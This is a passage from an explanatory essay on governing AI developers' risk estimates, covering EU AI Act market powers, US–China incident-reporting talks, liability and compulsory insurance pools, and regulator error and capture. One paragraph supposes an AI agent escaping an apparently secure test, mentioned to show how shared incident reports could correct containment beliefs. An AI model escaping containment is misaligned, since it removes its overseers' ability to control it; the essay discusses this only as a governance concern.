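The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission overrule a developer's judgment of risk, however optimistic the developer is. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to serious risks.

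The Commission's power over the market stops at the EU's borders, though. A company could withdraw a model from Europe, sell it elsewhere and continue to use it for its own research. Withdrawal might prevent harm from public use in Europe, but not a catastrophe that begins in an American or Chinese laboratory. The prospect of losing European customers would still give a company some reason to comply before release.

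### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Neither government gained any say over the other's developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

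The channel could correct some low risk estimates. If Chinese developers learned that an American agent had escaped from an apparently secure test, they would have reason to doubt their own containment. But a government would first have to hear about the escape. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would need to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which to pass on. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash.

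Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would check this, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. At the Pacific leaders' meeting there, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). By December, the dialogue had at most added information.

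### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. This helps when a developer would otherwise count only its own losses, but helps much less when the developer underestimates the risk. Suppose a release would earn $3 billion, and an accident would cause $50 billion in damages. If the true chance of an accident is 10%, the developer should expect to pay $5 billion, which is more than the release would earn. A developer that puts the chance at 3.4% expects to pay only $1.7 billion and goes ahead.

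Compulsory insurance would make the developer take an insurer's estimate of the risk into account before the release. An insurer that correctly puts the chance at 10% has to charge at least $5 billion, so the release would lose money whatever the developer believes. Because the insurer's own money is at stake, it has reason to inspect the system, and it can offer a lower price in return for better precautions. A developer that considers itself unusually safe would have to convince the insurer. If one insurer covered several developers, its prices would also show which of them it considered safer.

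Competition between insurers could bring the problem back. If five insurers make errors as large as the developers' and the developer accepts the cheapest offer, the winning insurer will typically put the chance of an accident at 3.4% and charge about $1.7 billion. The release then goes ahead because of the insurer's mistake instead of the developer's. Insurers could raise their estimates to allow for this, but without a record of AI catastrophes they wouldn't know by how much.

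The American nuclear industry avoids much of this competition. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to have liability cover, and they now buy $500 million of it for each reactor site from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI could average several insurers' estimates, and in the example its price would be close to $5 billion. Requiring all developers to contribute to the larger claims would also give worried developers a financial reason to watch the optimistic ones, since they would help pay for a rival's accident. However, a pool with no competitors can overcharge.

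Insurance works badly for the largest losses because they exceed what developers and insurers can pay, and after human extinction nobody could make a claim. Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident and a separate 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the developer and its insurer can pay at most $20 billion. The average harm is about $100 billion, but the average payment is only $0.4 billion. If the insurer thought the catastrophe was ten times less likely, its estimate of the average payment would fall to $0.22 billion, and the price of insurance would mostly reflect the risk of ordinary accidents. A company earning billions might hardly notice the $0.18 billion difference.

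As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes limited harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The extra damages would be for the larger risk the developer took. Insurers would then have to pay for near misses, which would give them a reason to estimate how likely near misses are. The proposal depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe and on courts recognizing them.

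### The arrangements compared

The table describes the arrangements as they stood in December 2026. Coordinated pausing and compulsory insurance for AI were still only proposals.

| Arrangement | Whose estimate decides | Does it bind the most optimistic developer? | Voice for those who chose not to build | If someone refuses | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | First the worried scientists, then the Asilomar meeting | By reputation | Little | Disapproval, perhaps lost grants | Pooled estimates |
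| NIH guidelines, 1976 | The funding agency | If it takes public money | Some, through officials | Loss of funding | Transferred the decision |
| OpenAI's charter clause | OpenAI's, about its rival | No | None | No outside penalty | Could transfer the lead |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Each company's | No | None | Nothing | Adds information |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company's | Only if it volunteers | Possible, through the evaluators | Criticism | Adds information |
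| Coordinated pausing | Whoever finds a danger | If it joins | None, unless outsiders run the tests | Depends on the agreement | Pools test results and transfers the decision |
| White House accord | Each company's | By promise only | Possible, through auditors | Criticism | Adds information |
| Illinois's audit law | Mostly the company's | To the audit, if the law covers it | Possible, through auditors | Legal action | Adds information |
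| EU market powers | The Commission's | In the EU | Yes, through officials and scientists | Fines or loss of the market | Transfers the decision |
| US–China dialogue | Each government's or company's | No | Only through governments | Nothing | Adds information |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer's, through its price | If it can't operate uninsured | None directly | It can't operate legally | Partly transfers the decision |

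The arrangements that constrain overly optimistic organizations do so by controlling something they need, such as grants, customers or permission to operate. Most of the arrangements that AI companies had adopted by December provided more information but left the decision with the company.

### When the outsider is wrong

An outside body may repeat the developers' mistakes, because much of its evidence comes from them. In the earlier example with a true risk of 10% and a limit of 5%, at least one of five developers wants to build 72% of the time. If a regulator with independent errors of the same size must also approve the system, the chance that it goes ahead falls to 16%. If half the variance in the errors is common to the developers and the regulator, the chance falls only from 53% to 19%. A regulator that made exactly the same error as the developers would approve every system they wanted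 to build.

A regulator may also come to serve the companies it oversees, which economists call capture. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, fees or their next job have reason to avoid harsh conclusions. Under the White House accord, the companies meet to set standards and best practices. They know the technology best, but they could choose standards they already meet or that smaller competitors can't afford.

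Outside control also blocks some beneficial systems. At a true risk of 2%, such a regulator would wrongly refuse 17% of the time, as often as a lone developer. If three governments each had a veto and made independent errors, at least one would refuse 43% of the time. A country might also hold back its own developers while those in another country continued. Trump has given a similar reason for his reluctance to add guardrails, saying he wants to preserve American leadership.

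A wrong refusal does less harm if the regulator can easily reverse it. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after a few years of experiments, and biologists then did most of the work they had postponed. A temporary refusal, with a list of tests that would change it, would set an AI developer back less than a permanent ban. But it would still do harm, since patients who could have used a new medicine during the delay may die before it arrives.
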